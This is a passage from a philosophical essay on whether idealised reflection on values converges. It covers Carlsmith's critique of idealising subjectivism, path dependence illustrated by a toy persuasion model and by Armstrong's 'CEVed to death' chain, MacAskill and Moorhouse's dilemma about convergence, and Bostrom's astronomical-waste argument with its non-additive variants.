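The same doubt arises about much smaller changes. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, but she now thinks of it as something like brainwashing. Asking whether the method would have worked with any message doesn't settle the matter. That test rightly rules out an orator who could have talked her into anything, but it also rules out people's attachment to the town they were raised in, which few of them regard as brainwashing, even though they would have grown attached to a different town if raised there. And the novel would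 pass the test, since it might work only because of what it says.

Something has to determine which idealisation procedures count. Carlsmith considers three possibilities: a standard independent of a person's attitudes, the attitudes she has now, and the attitudes she would have once idealised.

### A standard independent of the person

Full information is the best candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on what Anna thinks of it. It corrects plain mistakes about means, such as Fred's about the diamond. It also appeals to anti-realists because, once Anna knows all the facts, anything left to decide is up to her.

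It is less clear why the result should have authority over someone who doesn't want the facts, such as a man who prefers a comfortable illusion and takes steps to protect it. The idealised self may also be very different from the original. Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would not usually find it helpful to ask what the dog would want if its brain were the size of a galaxy. If that enhanced dog has no authority over the real one, a defender of idealisation has to explain why galaxy Joe has any over Joe. Learning the same facts in a different order might also produce a different galaxy Joe.

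Even a single fully informed Anna might still be torn between loyalty to her brother and fairness to a stranger. Subjectivists usually agree with Hume that facts alone don't settle what to want for its own sake, so learning more may not resolve her conflict. Reflective equilibrium doesn't resolve it either until someone decides how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong judgement about a particular case. One suggestion is to use the balance that works in science, where people can check their answers, but a preference for simplicity helps in physics only if the truths of physics tend to be simple, and subjectivists don't think there are independent truths about value for a simple principle to match.

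Other details of the procedure raise the same problem. A debate among a thousand copies of Anna needs rules about who speaks and how they vote. Many philosophers trust what she wants when she is calm over what she wants when she is furious, but her fury might be what makes her take an injustice seriously, and anyone who calls it a bias has to say what it distorts.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that these thought experiments usually pause the world, so that nobody starves while Anna thinks. In real life, many people commit to a cause because they feel desperate about what is happening now. If Anna reflects in a world where all is well, she might end up more interested in protecting plans for utopia than in rescuing anyone. It may be better to reflect without that desperation, but saying so is already a value judgement.

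### The attitudes a person has now

We could leave these choices to Anna. Yudkowsky's CEV does this in part, since it is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wish they were. But Anna may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about everything else. If so, telling her to choose a method of reflection by using the best one doesn't help, because she can't settle which one is best.

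Carlsmith doubts that most people have a definite method for idealising their values. A defender might say that Anna already has one, implicit in the way she thinks, and that only the result is unknown, as with a long sum she hasn't finished. But the kind of debate that Ben would set up among his copies might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast or which books he had read lately. His answer to which of those occasions represented the real Ben might depend on the same things.

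If Anna's views about reflection decide how her values are idealised, they can override her other views, and it is hard to say why they should. When a man wants his colleague to suffer but wishes he didn't, most idealisers side with the wish. But both are desires, and the wish doesn't obviously deserve priority just because it is about the other desire. A kind man who was brought up to admire ruthlessness might wish that he didn't pity his rivals, and few people would want an idealisation to remove the pity. Anna may also care about being consistent, but she cares about her brother and the stranger too, and it isn't clear why an idealisation should remove one of those concerns to make her consistent.

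The present Anna could also be wrong about how to reflect. She might endorse a method, then reject it on learning that it would make her stop caring about her friends. A theory on which her endorsement makes a method right can't explain what she got wrong when she endorsed it. A member of a sect might think that the right way to reflect is never to read the sect's critics. By his own standard, his idealised values are roughly the ones he already has. Objecting that he wouldn't use that standard if he were better informed appeals to his idealised attitudes rather than his present ones.

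### The attitudes an idealised person would have

If Anna should be idealised in the way that an idealised Anna would choose, we need to know which idealised Anna to ask. We can't say "the one idealised in the right way", because the right way is what we were trying to find out.

It is not enough to require that the person who comes out of a procedure endorses it, because almost any procedure could pass that test. A cult leader who brainwashes Anna into wanting nothing but paperclips can also make her believe that he cured her of a lifelong delusion, and she will then sincerely endorse what he did. He may not even need to give her that belief, since someone who cares only about paperclips has good reason to be glad that she now spends her time making them.

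A mixed approach would start from Anna's present attitudes and add a lot of checking. In one of Carlsmith's versions, ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He asks why not use a hundred copies, or give them a billion years. Whatever numbers we choose, we could always choose larger ones. In practice, Anna would stop when she ran out of time or money, and that would be sensible. But the subjectivist says that the output of the procedure *makes* something valuable for her, so he has to explain why the output at this stopping point does so, when a slightly longer process might have caught another mistake.

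A moral realist avoids this problem because she can say that the checking is meant to find the moral truth. But she still has to show that a particular kind of reflection leads to it.

### Tolerating vagueness

The subjectivist can hope that nearly every sensible way of idealising Anna would lead to the same values. Then it wouldn't matter much that nobody could say which way was right.

Carlsmith thinks a looser standard might still be useful even if Anna's idealised selves don't agree. "Bald" has no exact cutoff, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, the idealised Annas may disagree about a great deal, but perhaps none of the plausible ones want her to torture cats or spend her life eating bricks. In that case, it would be a mistake for her to do either. People who can't agree on a voting system can still reject one that would leave them all worse off. But if half of the idealised Annas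 want a galaxy full of minds and the other half want it left as wilderness, the looser standard gives her no answer about the galaxy.

Some people still think it is safe to bet on convergence. If good procedures agree, a person who ignores them misses something important, and if they disagree, she supposedly loses nothing by following one of them, because no result has more authority than another. Another comment on Carlsmith's essay argued that this is true only for someone with few firm convictions. A woman who has thought hard about preventing suffering and cares deeply about it could follow a procedure that is no better justified than its rivals and end up giving up the cause. The comment recommends that she work out the details she is unsure about using cautious procedures, which she expects not to change that conviction. Carlsmith agreed that confidence in one's values seems to favour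 caution, but added that very unsure people might reasonably be cautious too.

### Small steps and interim theories

Another reply to Carlsmith drops idealisation as a definition of value but keeps it as a way of making progress. Someone fending off a catastrophe or competing with rivals is in a bad position to work out what ultimately matters. But she can probably imagine a version of herself who is safe and has time to think, and whom she would trust more than her present self. That version could then choose a further small improvement, and so on, with each version approving the next.

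This is better than a procedure that only has to be approved by the person it produces. The brainwashed Anna approves of her brainwashing, but the earlier Anna would have refused it. Small steps require approval in advance, but they don't guarantee that the first Anna would like where she ends up. A long series of changes, each acceptable to the person making it, can lead somewhere she would have found horrible. The reply includes the concession that the method is most useful at the start, when there are obvious and urgent things to fix, and that the hard choices come back later. Even the early steps can favour some of Anna's desires over others. In a group, they can change who has power. If a country gives one region schools and computers ten years before the rest, that region will have more say in choosing the second step.

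Another suggestion was that idealising subjectivism could be a placeholder until people understand what morality really is. Somebody very early in the history of mathematics, unable to say what makes a mathematical claim true, might decide to believe whatever an idealised version of herself would believe about numbers. That is a poor theory of mathematics by today's standards, but it might have served her well at the time.

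Carlsmith used to think something similar. If there is a moral truth that reflection reliably finds, a person who follows her idealised attitudes will reach it. If there is a moral truth that reflection might miss, reflection is still her best attempt to find it. And if value just is what her idealised self would value, she can't go wrong. All three views seem to recommend the same thing, so she wouldn't have to choose between them before starting. He has since become less confident, because the advice to "do your idealisation procedure" assumes that there is a definite procedure to do.

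The interim theory also relies on the hope that ethics will one day have something like mathematical proof. A critic can object that there is no sign of this, but a defender can reply that people may not be clever enough yet, and that an unanswered question is only weak evidence that no answer exists.

### Choosing one's values

Carlsmith concludes that people have to create their values in part and can't expect to discover all of them. Suppose Anna believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. Her theory now implies that she should do whatever she would do in her current situation. She can't look that up, so at some point she has to decide.

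Carlsmith borrows a distinction between passive and active ethics from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A passive agent tries to match an existing standard, while an active one partly makes the standard by choosing. He thinks that subjectivists need to make active choices throughout reflection, including about how to reflect, and that their view is closer to existentialism than many of them realise. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to accept such a self as his standard, even if every good procedure led to Voldemort, because what he would become is one more fact he has to decide how to respond to.

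A cruel man who learns that reflection would make him kind is also free to refuse, and Carlsmith's view has no outside standard that makes his refusal a mistake. Other subjectivist views also have trouble with coherent cruelty, but they can at least criticise a cruel man whose idealised self would be kind.

As another reader objected, Anna can't stand outside all her influences and pick the ones she likes, because her picking depends on them too. And if she isn't trying to get anything right, her choice might seem as arbitrary as choosing between two identical bales of hay. Carlsmith admits that he doesn't have a full answer, but he points out that choosing a career feels different from choosing between the bales. Even people who think that neither career is the right one are far from indifferent. That is some evidence that the two kinds of choice differ, though it doesn't explain what makes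 the choice of career more than arbitrary.

### Idealised selves as advisers

Anna can accept all of these arguments and still ask what she would think if she knew more. If she treats her idealised selves as advisers, she can consult several of them, give their opinions different weights and ignore one that seems to have gone wrong.

Carlsmith himself sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere, watch how his actions affect other people and take as long as it likes. The ghost isn't much cleverer than he is and can't alter its own mind. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He trusts it more than he would trust galaxy Joe, partly because he has a fair idea of what it knows that he doesn't. He begins to trust it less when he imagines it copying itself, building a civilisation and becoming harder and harder to understand.

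This suggests giving an idealised self more weight when you can say what mistake it would be correcting, as with Fred's guess about the diamond. This rule of thumb is less helpful for distant galaxies, where most people have no settled opinion to correct. An adviser who had thought about the matter for ten thousand years might still point out consequences Anna had missed, such as that the minds she wanted to create would suffer. But if the adviser just preferred wilderness, Anna would have to decide how much that preference should count.

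## The view that equally good reflection can end in different places

Reflection is path dependent if its result depends on the order or circumstances in which a person reflects, even when she ends up with the same information. Path dependence is more awkward for subjectivists than disagreement between Anna and Ben, because Anna herself could have several idealised selves who want different things, even though none has made a mistake.

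On this view, when facts and logic leave a question open, the way people reflect can affect the answer they reach, and further reflection may never undo the difference. Nobody thinks this is true of all reflection. Fred, for example, will want box B no matter when he learns about the diamond.

### The order of arguments and experiences

No human brain can take in everything at once, so a teacher has to choose what to say first. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* applied this to an AI trying to work out what he would want if he knew more. A hundred heartwarming stories might make him care more about others, while a hundred stories about people mistreating each other might make him care less.

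Even if the AI tells him all two hundred stories, as a defender of convergence will say it should, the first hundred may change how he hears the rest. If they have made him fond of people, he may think the cruel stories show what fear and poverty do to them. If they have made him a cynic, he may look for a selfish motive behind every kindness. Likewise, a woman who nurses her dying father and then works in a bank may see the bank differently from one who did them in the opposite order. Psychologists can test for small effects of order in the laboratory, but they can't observe a thousand years of reflection.

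A person's hopes for himself can make his final values either harder or easier to predict. Yudkowsky notes that if someone is unsure what kind of person to become, hundreds or millions of later decisions may depend on the answer. But a man who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

### A toy model of persuasion

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the order in which someone considers two arguments could permanently affect their view. Anna's view about distant galaxies is a number x, where 0 means leaving them all as wilderness and 1 means filling them all with minds. She starts at 0.4.

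Argument A supports a view of 1, and persuades her only if her own view is at most 0.6 away from 1. Argument B supports a view of 0, and persuades her only if her own view is at most 0.5 away from 0. Whenever an argument persuades her, she moves halfway to its conclusion.

If she hears A first, the gap is exactly 0.6, so she moves to 0.7. That is too far from 0 for B to persuade her, and each time she hears A again she gets closer to 1. If she hears B first, she moves to 0.2, which is too far from 1 for A to persuade her, and hearing B again moves her towards 0. In either case, she keeps moving in the same direction however many times she hears both arguments.

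| How Anna reflects, starting from 0.4 | Her view after each step | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, A first, then alternating | 0.7, 0.7, 0.85, 0.85, … | 1 |
| Thresholds, B first, then alternating | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, … | 0 |
| No thresholds, A first, then alternating | 0.7, 0.35, 0.675, 0.3375, … | swinging between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| No thresholds, both pulls averaged at each step | 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875, … | 1/2 |

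Order matters only for people who start between 0.4 and 0.5, because they are the only ones open to both arguments. Anyone who starts below 0.4 ends up at 0, and anyone who starts above 0.5 ends up at 1, whichever argument they hear first. So two people can end up at opposite ends either because they started in different places or because they happened to hear the arguments in a different order.

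Someone with these thresholds rejects an argument when its conclusion is too far from what she already believes. This can be reasonable, though an idealiser may call it closed-mindedness and want to remove it. If a clever argument concludes that Anna should torture her cat, she has good reason to think that one of its premises is false, even if she can't say which. Reflective equilibrium allows this reasoning because it lets a firm judgement count against a principle.

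Without thresholds, each argument moves Anna halfway every time she hears it. If she keeps hearing the two in turn, she ends up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, whichever came first. Her view then depends heavily on which argument she heard last and no longer on where she started. This version assumes that she is always open to persuasion and that each new argument halves the effect of the old one. She never settles, so somebody has to decide when she has finished.

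Suppose instead that Anna considers both arguments together at each step and averages their pulls. Order then no longer matters, and she settles at 1/2. This assumes that she can keep both arguments in mind and that they deserve equal weight. If she gives A a share w of the weight, each step takes her from x to x/2 + w/2. The only view this leaves unchanged is w, so she settles there wherever she starts. If A gets 80% of the weight, for example, she ends up at 0.8. Averaging removes the effect of order but makes the result depend entirely on the weights, which Anna has to get from somewhere other than the two arguments.

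A real argument can also turn out to have a false premise, and a careful thinker who discovers this will stop being moved by the argument, no matter when she first heard it. The model applies only to the arguments that remain after all such discoveries. A defender of convergence may hope that few will remain, or that nearly all of them will support the same conclusion.

### Conflicts between principles and judgements

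Reflective equilibrium also needs weights. Suppose a woman believes in maximising average well-being and hears an argument that eugenics would do so, but eugenics seems plainly wrong to her. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, list four ways she could respond. She could ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or tolerate the mismatch because she judges the case different enough from those the principle describes.

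Baumgaertner and Lassiter imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who begin with the same views and have considered the same cases. When their intuition about a new case conflicts with their principle, Tweedledee ignores the intuition and Tweedledum changes the principle. Both have applied the method correctly, but they will judge later cases by different principles. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had suggested that people might reach different equilibria because they start from different places. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that this can happen even when people start from the same place.

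They tested this with a computer simulation. Each case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features, and each simulated thinker has a rule for sorting cases and some intuitions about them. The thinkers work alone, and the model guarantees that each reaches an equilibrium, but the group rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. Thinkers could diverge even when they shared a lot, such as their first rule, their intuitions or their way of handling conflicts.

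The simulation deliberately makes reflection easier than it is in life, so Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect real thinkers working alone to do no better. That inference is strongest for people who consider cases one at a time, as the simulated thinkers do. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a model in which all the cases are available from the start. It scores a thinker's position by a weighted average of how well the theory accounts for her judgements, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful her judgements are to the ones she began with.

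Suppose Ben thinks it is always wrong to kill one person to save five, but also thinks a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. If he puts a lot of weight on having a systematic theory, he will probably keep the principle and give up his judgement about the trolley. If he puts more weight on being faithful to his first judgements, he will probably add an exception to the principle. Even when he can see every case at once, he still has to choose how much weight to give each of these aims.

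Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities reach a shared equilibrium, it is probably because their members interact. CEV imagines people growing up together, so they might come to agree by influencing each other too, but another group of equally careful people might reach a different agreement in the same way. People can also agree because they made similar choices along the way, in which case we learn little from their agreement about the subject they were considering.

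Whether people come to agree also depends on whether they stay attached to their starting views. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) models agents who influence one another's preferences. In one version, the agents end up agreeing. In another, each agent has a fixed anchor that keeps pulling it back, and the agents generally come to rest with different beliefs. If they respond strongly enough to one another, there can also be more than one resting point, and one example with two agents has three. Even two agents with the same anchor may disagree, because one may be pulled further from it than the other. These results come from a mathematical model rather than from observing people, but they show that conversation alone doesn't guarantee agreement.

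### Changes to the person who judges

So far the thinkers have changed their opinions. They could also change themselves, and the changed person would then decide what to change next. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the LessWrong post about CEV to show where this might lead him. He gives a number to each version of himself:

1. Armstrong 1, the real one, wants to value other people more.
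2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he cares equally about every sentient creature.
4. Armstrong 4 finds the boundary of sentience unclear and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
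6. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be beauty in anything, so he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Each version approves of the next step, but the first would be appalled by the last. Armstrong claims only that he might end up like this, and he mentions other possible endings, such as complete indifference. He refuses to give Armstrong 7's values any credit for having developed from his own. He says torture could probably make him accept any values, and nobody would think that gave those values authority over him. If someone objects that he would have chosen every step, he replies that he must choose a different path now that he knows where this one goes.

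The chain is not a very convincing example of flawless reflection. Several commenters on *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* found mistakes in it. Two things can differ even if the boundary between them is unclear, so Armstrong 4 has no good reason to care about a nettle as much as a dog. Armstrong 5's plan to value everything worthwhile is circular, and a cleverer version of him ought to notice that.

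But a chain can end in an awful result without such mistakes. Suppose a father wishes he were slightly less biased towards his own family. He makes the change and, now slightly more impartial, wishes for another of the same size. None of the steps has to involve any confusion, and after a hundred of them he may care no more about his daughter than about a stranger. A utilitarian might think he has finally become good, while the man who took the first step might think something terrible had happened to him.

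It is hard to say which step the father or Armstrong should have refused. A commenter imagines showing Armstrong's chain to an AI as an example of how CEV shouldn't work. The AI asks him to name the first forbidden step and the rule that forbids it. He isn't clever enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI then asks for his rule about which upgrades are safe.

Letting Armstrong 1 veto any path whose end he dislikes would solve his problem, but it would also let a profoundly racist man veto every path that ended with his giving up racism. Another commenter imagines a white man in the eighteenth century who rejects an argument for giving black people rights because it would also mean giving rights to women. The man correctly sees where the argument leads, but he is wrong to be horrified. Someone else suggested letting Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 debate, with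 Armstrong 7 winning if he persuades Armstrong 1. Somebody would then have to decide which kinds of persuasion are allowed, and the two Armstrongs may have different rules. A proposed compromise was to allow only two or three steps before checking with the original person, which limits both the damage and how much he can learn.

Armstrong wants his initial values to take priority when there is a large conflict. This anchor may save him from Armstrong 7, but like the anchors in the mathematical study, it has a drawback. If everyone is tied to their own starting values, people who start far apart will stay apart.

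Another of Armstrong's posts, *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, explains why reflection could settle too early. A person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when she no longer wants to change her values, and by then she may have lost one without missing it. Suppose she cares about preserving human cultures and about individual freedom, which often conflict. Balancing them is difficult, and at any point she could avoid the difficulty by dropping one. Her values would then be consistent, and she would have no reason to bring back the one she dropped. Because such losses tend to be permanent, a small accident early in a long process can greatly change the result.

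One commenter on that post thought that people might drop values simply because they are too demanding. Most people in Western countries have stopped honouring their ancestors, he says, although this would roughly fit their other values. Another doubted that values ever settle, because people adapt them to circumstances that keep changing. If so, idealised values may be like the Anna who swings between 1/3 and 2/3, and it would make more sense to ask which changes are acceptable than what the final values are.

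MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to widen these differences. Some people might remain more or less human, while others might enhance their bodies, or upload their minds and take one of a million other forms. They might also take advice from superintelligent AI systems with different training and personalities. Even an honest adviser could influence people by choosing what to tell them, because there will be more true and relevant things to say than anyone has time to hear. Anna might choose an adviser who talks mostly about suffering, become more worried about suffering, and then choose her next adviser with that worry in mind. Using many advisers would help, but she would still have to decide how to respond when they disagreed.

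### Random walks and valleys

MacAskill and Moorhouse picture moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction through a space of possible views. They don't say how fast two people would separate, but if both start at the same point and take n random steps of equal length, the typical distance between them is √(2n) steps. That is about 14 steps after 100 steps each, and about 1,400 after a million. If they instead walked in straight lines at an angle of one degree, they would be about 17,000 steps apart after a million.

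A weak pull towards a shared point stops two random walkers from drifting ever further apart. If each first moves 1% of the way back to that point at every step, they will typically stay about 10 steps apart however long they walk. Someone who believes in convergence therefore needs a steady influence that pulls everyone the same way, but doesn't have to show that reflection is free of accidents.

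Moral truth or shared human traits might lead people's reflection to the same place, though MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the traits are strong or precise enough. Reflection could also have several stable endpoints, so that people form groups instead of all agreeing or all ending in different places. The toy model with thresholds has two such endpoints, at 0 and 1, and a person who starts near the boundary between them can end at either.

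### Free parameters

Even a shared moral theory may leave a great deal open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that two people both become classical utilitarians, who want the world to contain as much happiness as possible. The two utilitarians still have to agree on what happiness is and which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call choices like these, which the theory doesn't settle, "free parameters". Even if the two utilitarians agree that a computer running the right program would have experiences, they need to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that for anti-realists, appealing to shared human preferences at this point is like hoping that two people will pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

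People who aren't utilitarians have more to settle. Someone who thinks that beauty or wilderness matters even if nobody benefits from it has to decide how much happiness it is worth. If she thinks that a second beautiful planet adds less than the first, she has to decide how much less. The idealisation procedure also has free parameters, such as how much inconsistency a person tolerates and how far she lets herself move from her starting views. Two people who differ about these might end up disagreeing even if they began with the same views about happiness and beauty.

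Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 such questions and that two people have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each. They will agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), but on average they will agree on 18. A pessimist will emphasise the 12%, and an optimist will reply that people who agree on 18 questions out of 20 share a broad pattern of values.

Which of them is right depends on what the remaining two questions are about. If the two people disagree about the exact rate at which extra planets lose value, each may still be fairly happy with the other's plan. If they disagree about whether a certain kind of computer is conscious, one may think a galaxy filled with those computers is full of joy while the other thinks the computers feel nothing. The questions are unlikely to be independent. People who care a lot about simplicity may answer many of them the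 same way, which would make complete agreement more common but would also make some people disagree about nearly everything.

After reflection, people would plausibly share broad values, because the arguments that persuade them usually appeal to concerns they already have. But they could agree on how to treat every person on Earth and still disagree about the galaxies.

### The dilemma for realists and anti-realists

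MacAskill and Moorhouse combine these points into a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the moral truth is probably strange, and people who learn it may not want to act on it. If anti-realism is true, there is little reason for people to end up with the same values. Either way, they think it is unlikely that nearly everyone will converge on the right values and act on them.

They grant that convergence is more likely if realism is true, but they worry that a truth independent of people's wishes may be far from what people want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. If that is possible, everyone could accept the moral truth and carry on as before, much as people agree they should give more to charity and then don't. If it isn't, people may avoid learning what morality requires, for the same reason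 they dislike lectures about charity.

A realist can question whether the moral truth would be so strange. If her moral intuitions are good evidence, the truth should have something in common with them. If they are such bad evidence that the truth looks nothing like them, it is hard to see how reflection that starts from them could find it. She can allow for some surprises, as there have been in physics, but physicists had experiments to correct their intuitions. Experiences might play a similar role in ethics if the goodness of a good experience is part of what it feels like, so that having it inclines people to believe it is good. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the best experiences might be so alien that no human could have them and remain human, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be a person without ceasing to be a bat.

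The worry that people will avoid the truth is also more about what actual people will do than about their idealised values. As most philosophers describe idealisation, it gives people the information whether or not they would have looked for it. If believing a moral truth always motivates people, and good reflection reliably leads them to believe it, their idealised values will converge even if their actual values never do. The realist half of the dilemma is a bigger problem for convergence if people can believe the truth without caring about it, because their idealised beliefs could then converge while their idealised desires still differed.

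If anti-realism is true, people's present preferences will not lead to full agreement, if only because each person cares more about their own hunger than a stranger's. A subjectivist can appeal to idealised preferences instead, but if people may each choose how to idealise, their idealised preferences can differ too. The subjectivist could insist that one procedure is correct for everyone, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that anyone suspicious of objective moral truths should be just as suspicious of a single correct procedure.

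Idealised people could still converge if anti-realism were true, because people can agree without there being anything for them to be right about. Nearly everyone enjoys sweet food because of evolution, not because sugar is objectively delicious. Shared moral attitudes could have the same kind of explanation. But the argument does show that an anti-realist needs such an explanation for every free parameter on which he expects agreement. Evolution may have given humans a shared concern for children, but it is hard to see how it could have given them a shared opinion about how best to use a star.

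MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it less plausible that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. They expect either hardly any convergence or much wider convergence, because something in the world would lead very different minds to the same views. This conclusion depends on their view that the best futures are a narrow target, so someone who counts agreement on a broad pattern as convergence need not accept it.

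### Whether more than one endpoint can be correct

For a moral realist, two endpoints that contradict each other can't both be correct. If careful reflection leads to five incompatible answers and each is equally likely, reflection is right at most 20% of the time. This is a reason to trust reflection less, but it doesn't show that there is no moral truth, just as five watches that disagree don't show that there is no correct time. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* claimed that if ten trillion starting points led to a thousand endpoints, moral realism would certainly be wrong and the process would be flawed. Neither conclusion follows, because realism doesn't imply that everyone who thinks carefully will find the truth, and, as another commenter replied, it is normal to have fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points.

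A small number of endpoints wouldn't be reassuring in itself. Another comment points out that if many starting points lead to a few endpoints, the process determines the result more than people's starting values do. A realist might welcome this as a sign that the process corrects people's errors, but a subjectivist who wants Anna's idealised values to be recognisably hers has more reason to worry.

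For a subjectivist, several endpoints can be correct if none is held to be the only good answer, as with Anna's choice between being a nun and a stockbroker. Her idealised selves may be less tolerant of each other's views about the galaxies. The self who wants them full of minds may think leaving them empty would be a tragedy, and the self who wants wilderness may think settling them would be vandalism. Each may be right by her own standards, but the present Anna can't work out from that what to hope for.

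Full information ought to include the fact that reflecting in a different order would have led to a different view. In the toy model, the Anna at 1 could learn that she would have ended up at 0 if she had heard B first. She might decide that her view is an accident and move towards the middle. She might equally decide that she was lucky to hear the better argument first, and the Anna at 0 could think the same. If both move towards the middle, knowing about path dependence reduces it. If only one does, they also disagree about whether path dependence is a reason to change their views.

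In the essay with Moorhouse, MacAskill says that he is much more likely to have strong reflective preferences about the use of the cosmos if humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly converge. If hardly any of them would converge, he expects his reflective preferences to be closer to present-day common sense.

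## The view that most people would come to want galaxies

Anna and Ben could end up with opposite plans for the galaxies and still agree that how people use them matters enormously. The best-known argument for caring about resources on this scale starts from the number of lives they could support.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. His higher estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain might need 10¹⁷, so each star could power 10²⁵ minds. Across the supercluster, that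 comes to about 10³⁸ lives per century. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

Bostrom thinks a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would lose all of that time. Reducing the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth 1% of the future, which is 10 million years if the future lasts a billion years. On Ord's figures, a delay of 10 million years would also put about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies out of range, so the safer course would still be better.

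### From one good life to the trillionth

Bostrom argues that people who aren't utilitarians should also mind the waste. They may think a good life consists of friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. His conclusion still follows if they accept that a person's welfare doesn't count for less just because many other people are also doing well, or just because it comes later.

Most people accept something like these conditions in ordinary cases. If a flood traps one man in a village and another in a city of 20 million, they don't think the second man matters less because so many of his neighbours are safe and happy. They also don't think the long delay would excuse someone who buries poison that will kill a child in 200 years.

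Suppose Anna thinks her neighbour's daughter's happy life is good in itself, apart from the pleasure it gives the girl's parents. A similar girl might live near a distant star in 10,000 years. The distance, the date and the number of other happy children don't seem like good reasons to think that girl's life would matter less. If Anna rejects all three, she has no reason to think that the thousandth such life, or the trillionth, is worth less than the first. She may never have felt anything about a trillion lives, but the argument only applies a judgement she already makes about one.

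She could resist by denying that creating happy people is good. She might want everyone who exists to have a good life and see no loss in a life that never starts. Bostrom says that on a version of this view, if nobody alive today could live to use the galaxies, sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years off each existing life. Extinction would then be a terrible disaster, but comparable to ongoing ones such as poverty and disease.

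Anna might also care about variety, and think that after the first trillion lives, the next trillion would be much the same. Bostrom replies that she would still want galaxies if just one significant part of what she values keeps adding up. Suppose variety can add at most 1,000 points to her rating of a world, while each good life adds a trillionth of a point apart from any variety it brings. With 10²³ lives, those contributions total 100 billion points, so variety hardly affects her rating.

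The argument is strongest against someone who believes that good lives are valuable in themselves but has never thought about large numbers of them, and weaker against someone who isn't sure what she believes. As with Singer's drowning child, Anna can become consistent in more than one way. She could decide that she was glad about her neighbour's daughter because she knows her, and that she never cared about lives in general.

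### Theories that don't add lives together

Some theories of value don't treat the value of a world as the sum of the value of the lives in it. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them, so adding a huge number of lives may make little difference. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many such theories still behave as if they were additive when the background population, meaning the individuals whom the choice doesn't affect, is large enough.

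In their example, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can either double everyone's welfare to 2, or leave it unchanged and create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Someone who adds up welfare prefers creating new people if there would be more than about 6.7 billion of them. Someone who cares about average welfare always prefers to help the existing people, because that raises the average to 2, while adding new people can't raise it above 1.5.

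Suppose there is also a background population of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) individuals with a welfare of 1. Doubling the welfare of 10 billion people now raises the average by only about 0.00001. Creating a trillion people with a welfare of 1.5 raises it by about 0.0005, 50 times as much. The averager now prefers creating the new people if there are more than about 20 billion of them. She acts as if each new life added its welfare minus the background average of 1. Tarsney and Thomas prove that this holds generally as the background population grows. They also show that various egalitarian theories come to resemble prioritarianism, which adds up people's welfare but gives extra weight to improvements for the badly off.

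The background could include past people, wild animals and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is much larger than the present human population, since Earth alone supports trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals at any one time. Someone who thinks insects have no welfare will count fewer individuals.

Whether the averager favours creating more people depends on how their welfare would compare with the background average. If the background population had an average welfare of 2, new people with a welfare of 1.5 would lower the average, and the averager would want the galaxies left empty. But if most wild animals have miserable lives, even a barely pleasant human life raises the average.

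The background also has to be large compared with the number of new people. In the example with a quadrillion background individuals, adding another quadrillion people raises the average by 0.25, but adding a thousand times as many raises it by just under 0.5. At Bostrom's 10 billion people per star, even the low count of 10²¹ reachable stars could hold 10³¹ people at once. That is probably more than all the animals that have ever lived on Earth, since ten quintillion animals, replaced every year for four billion years, would total only 4 × 10²⁸. An averager who looks only at Earth's history therefore has a strong reason to want a larger population, but she may not care much about the last billion galaxies. She would value them all almost linearly only if there were vast numbers of aliens elsewhere. There might be, since the observable universe is probably a small part of the whole, but nobody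 knows.

### A faint preference and a large fortune

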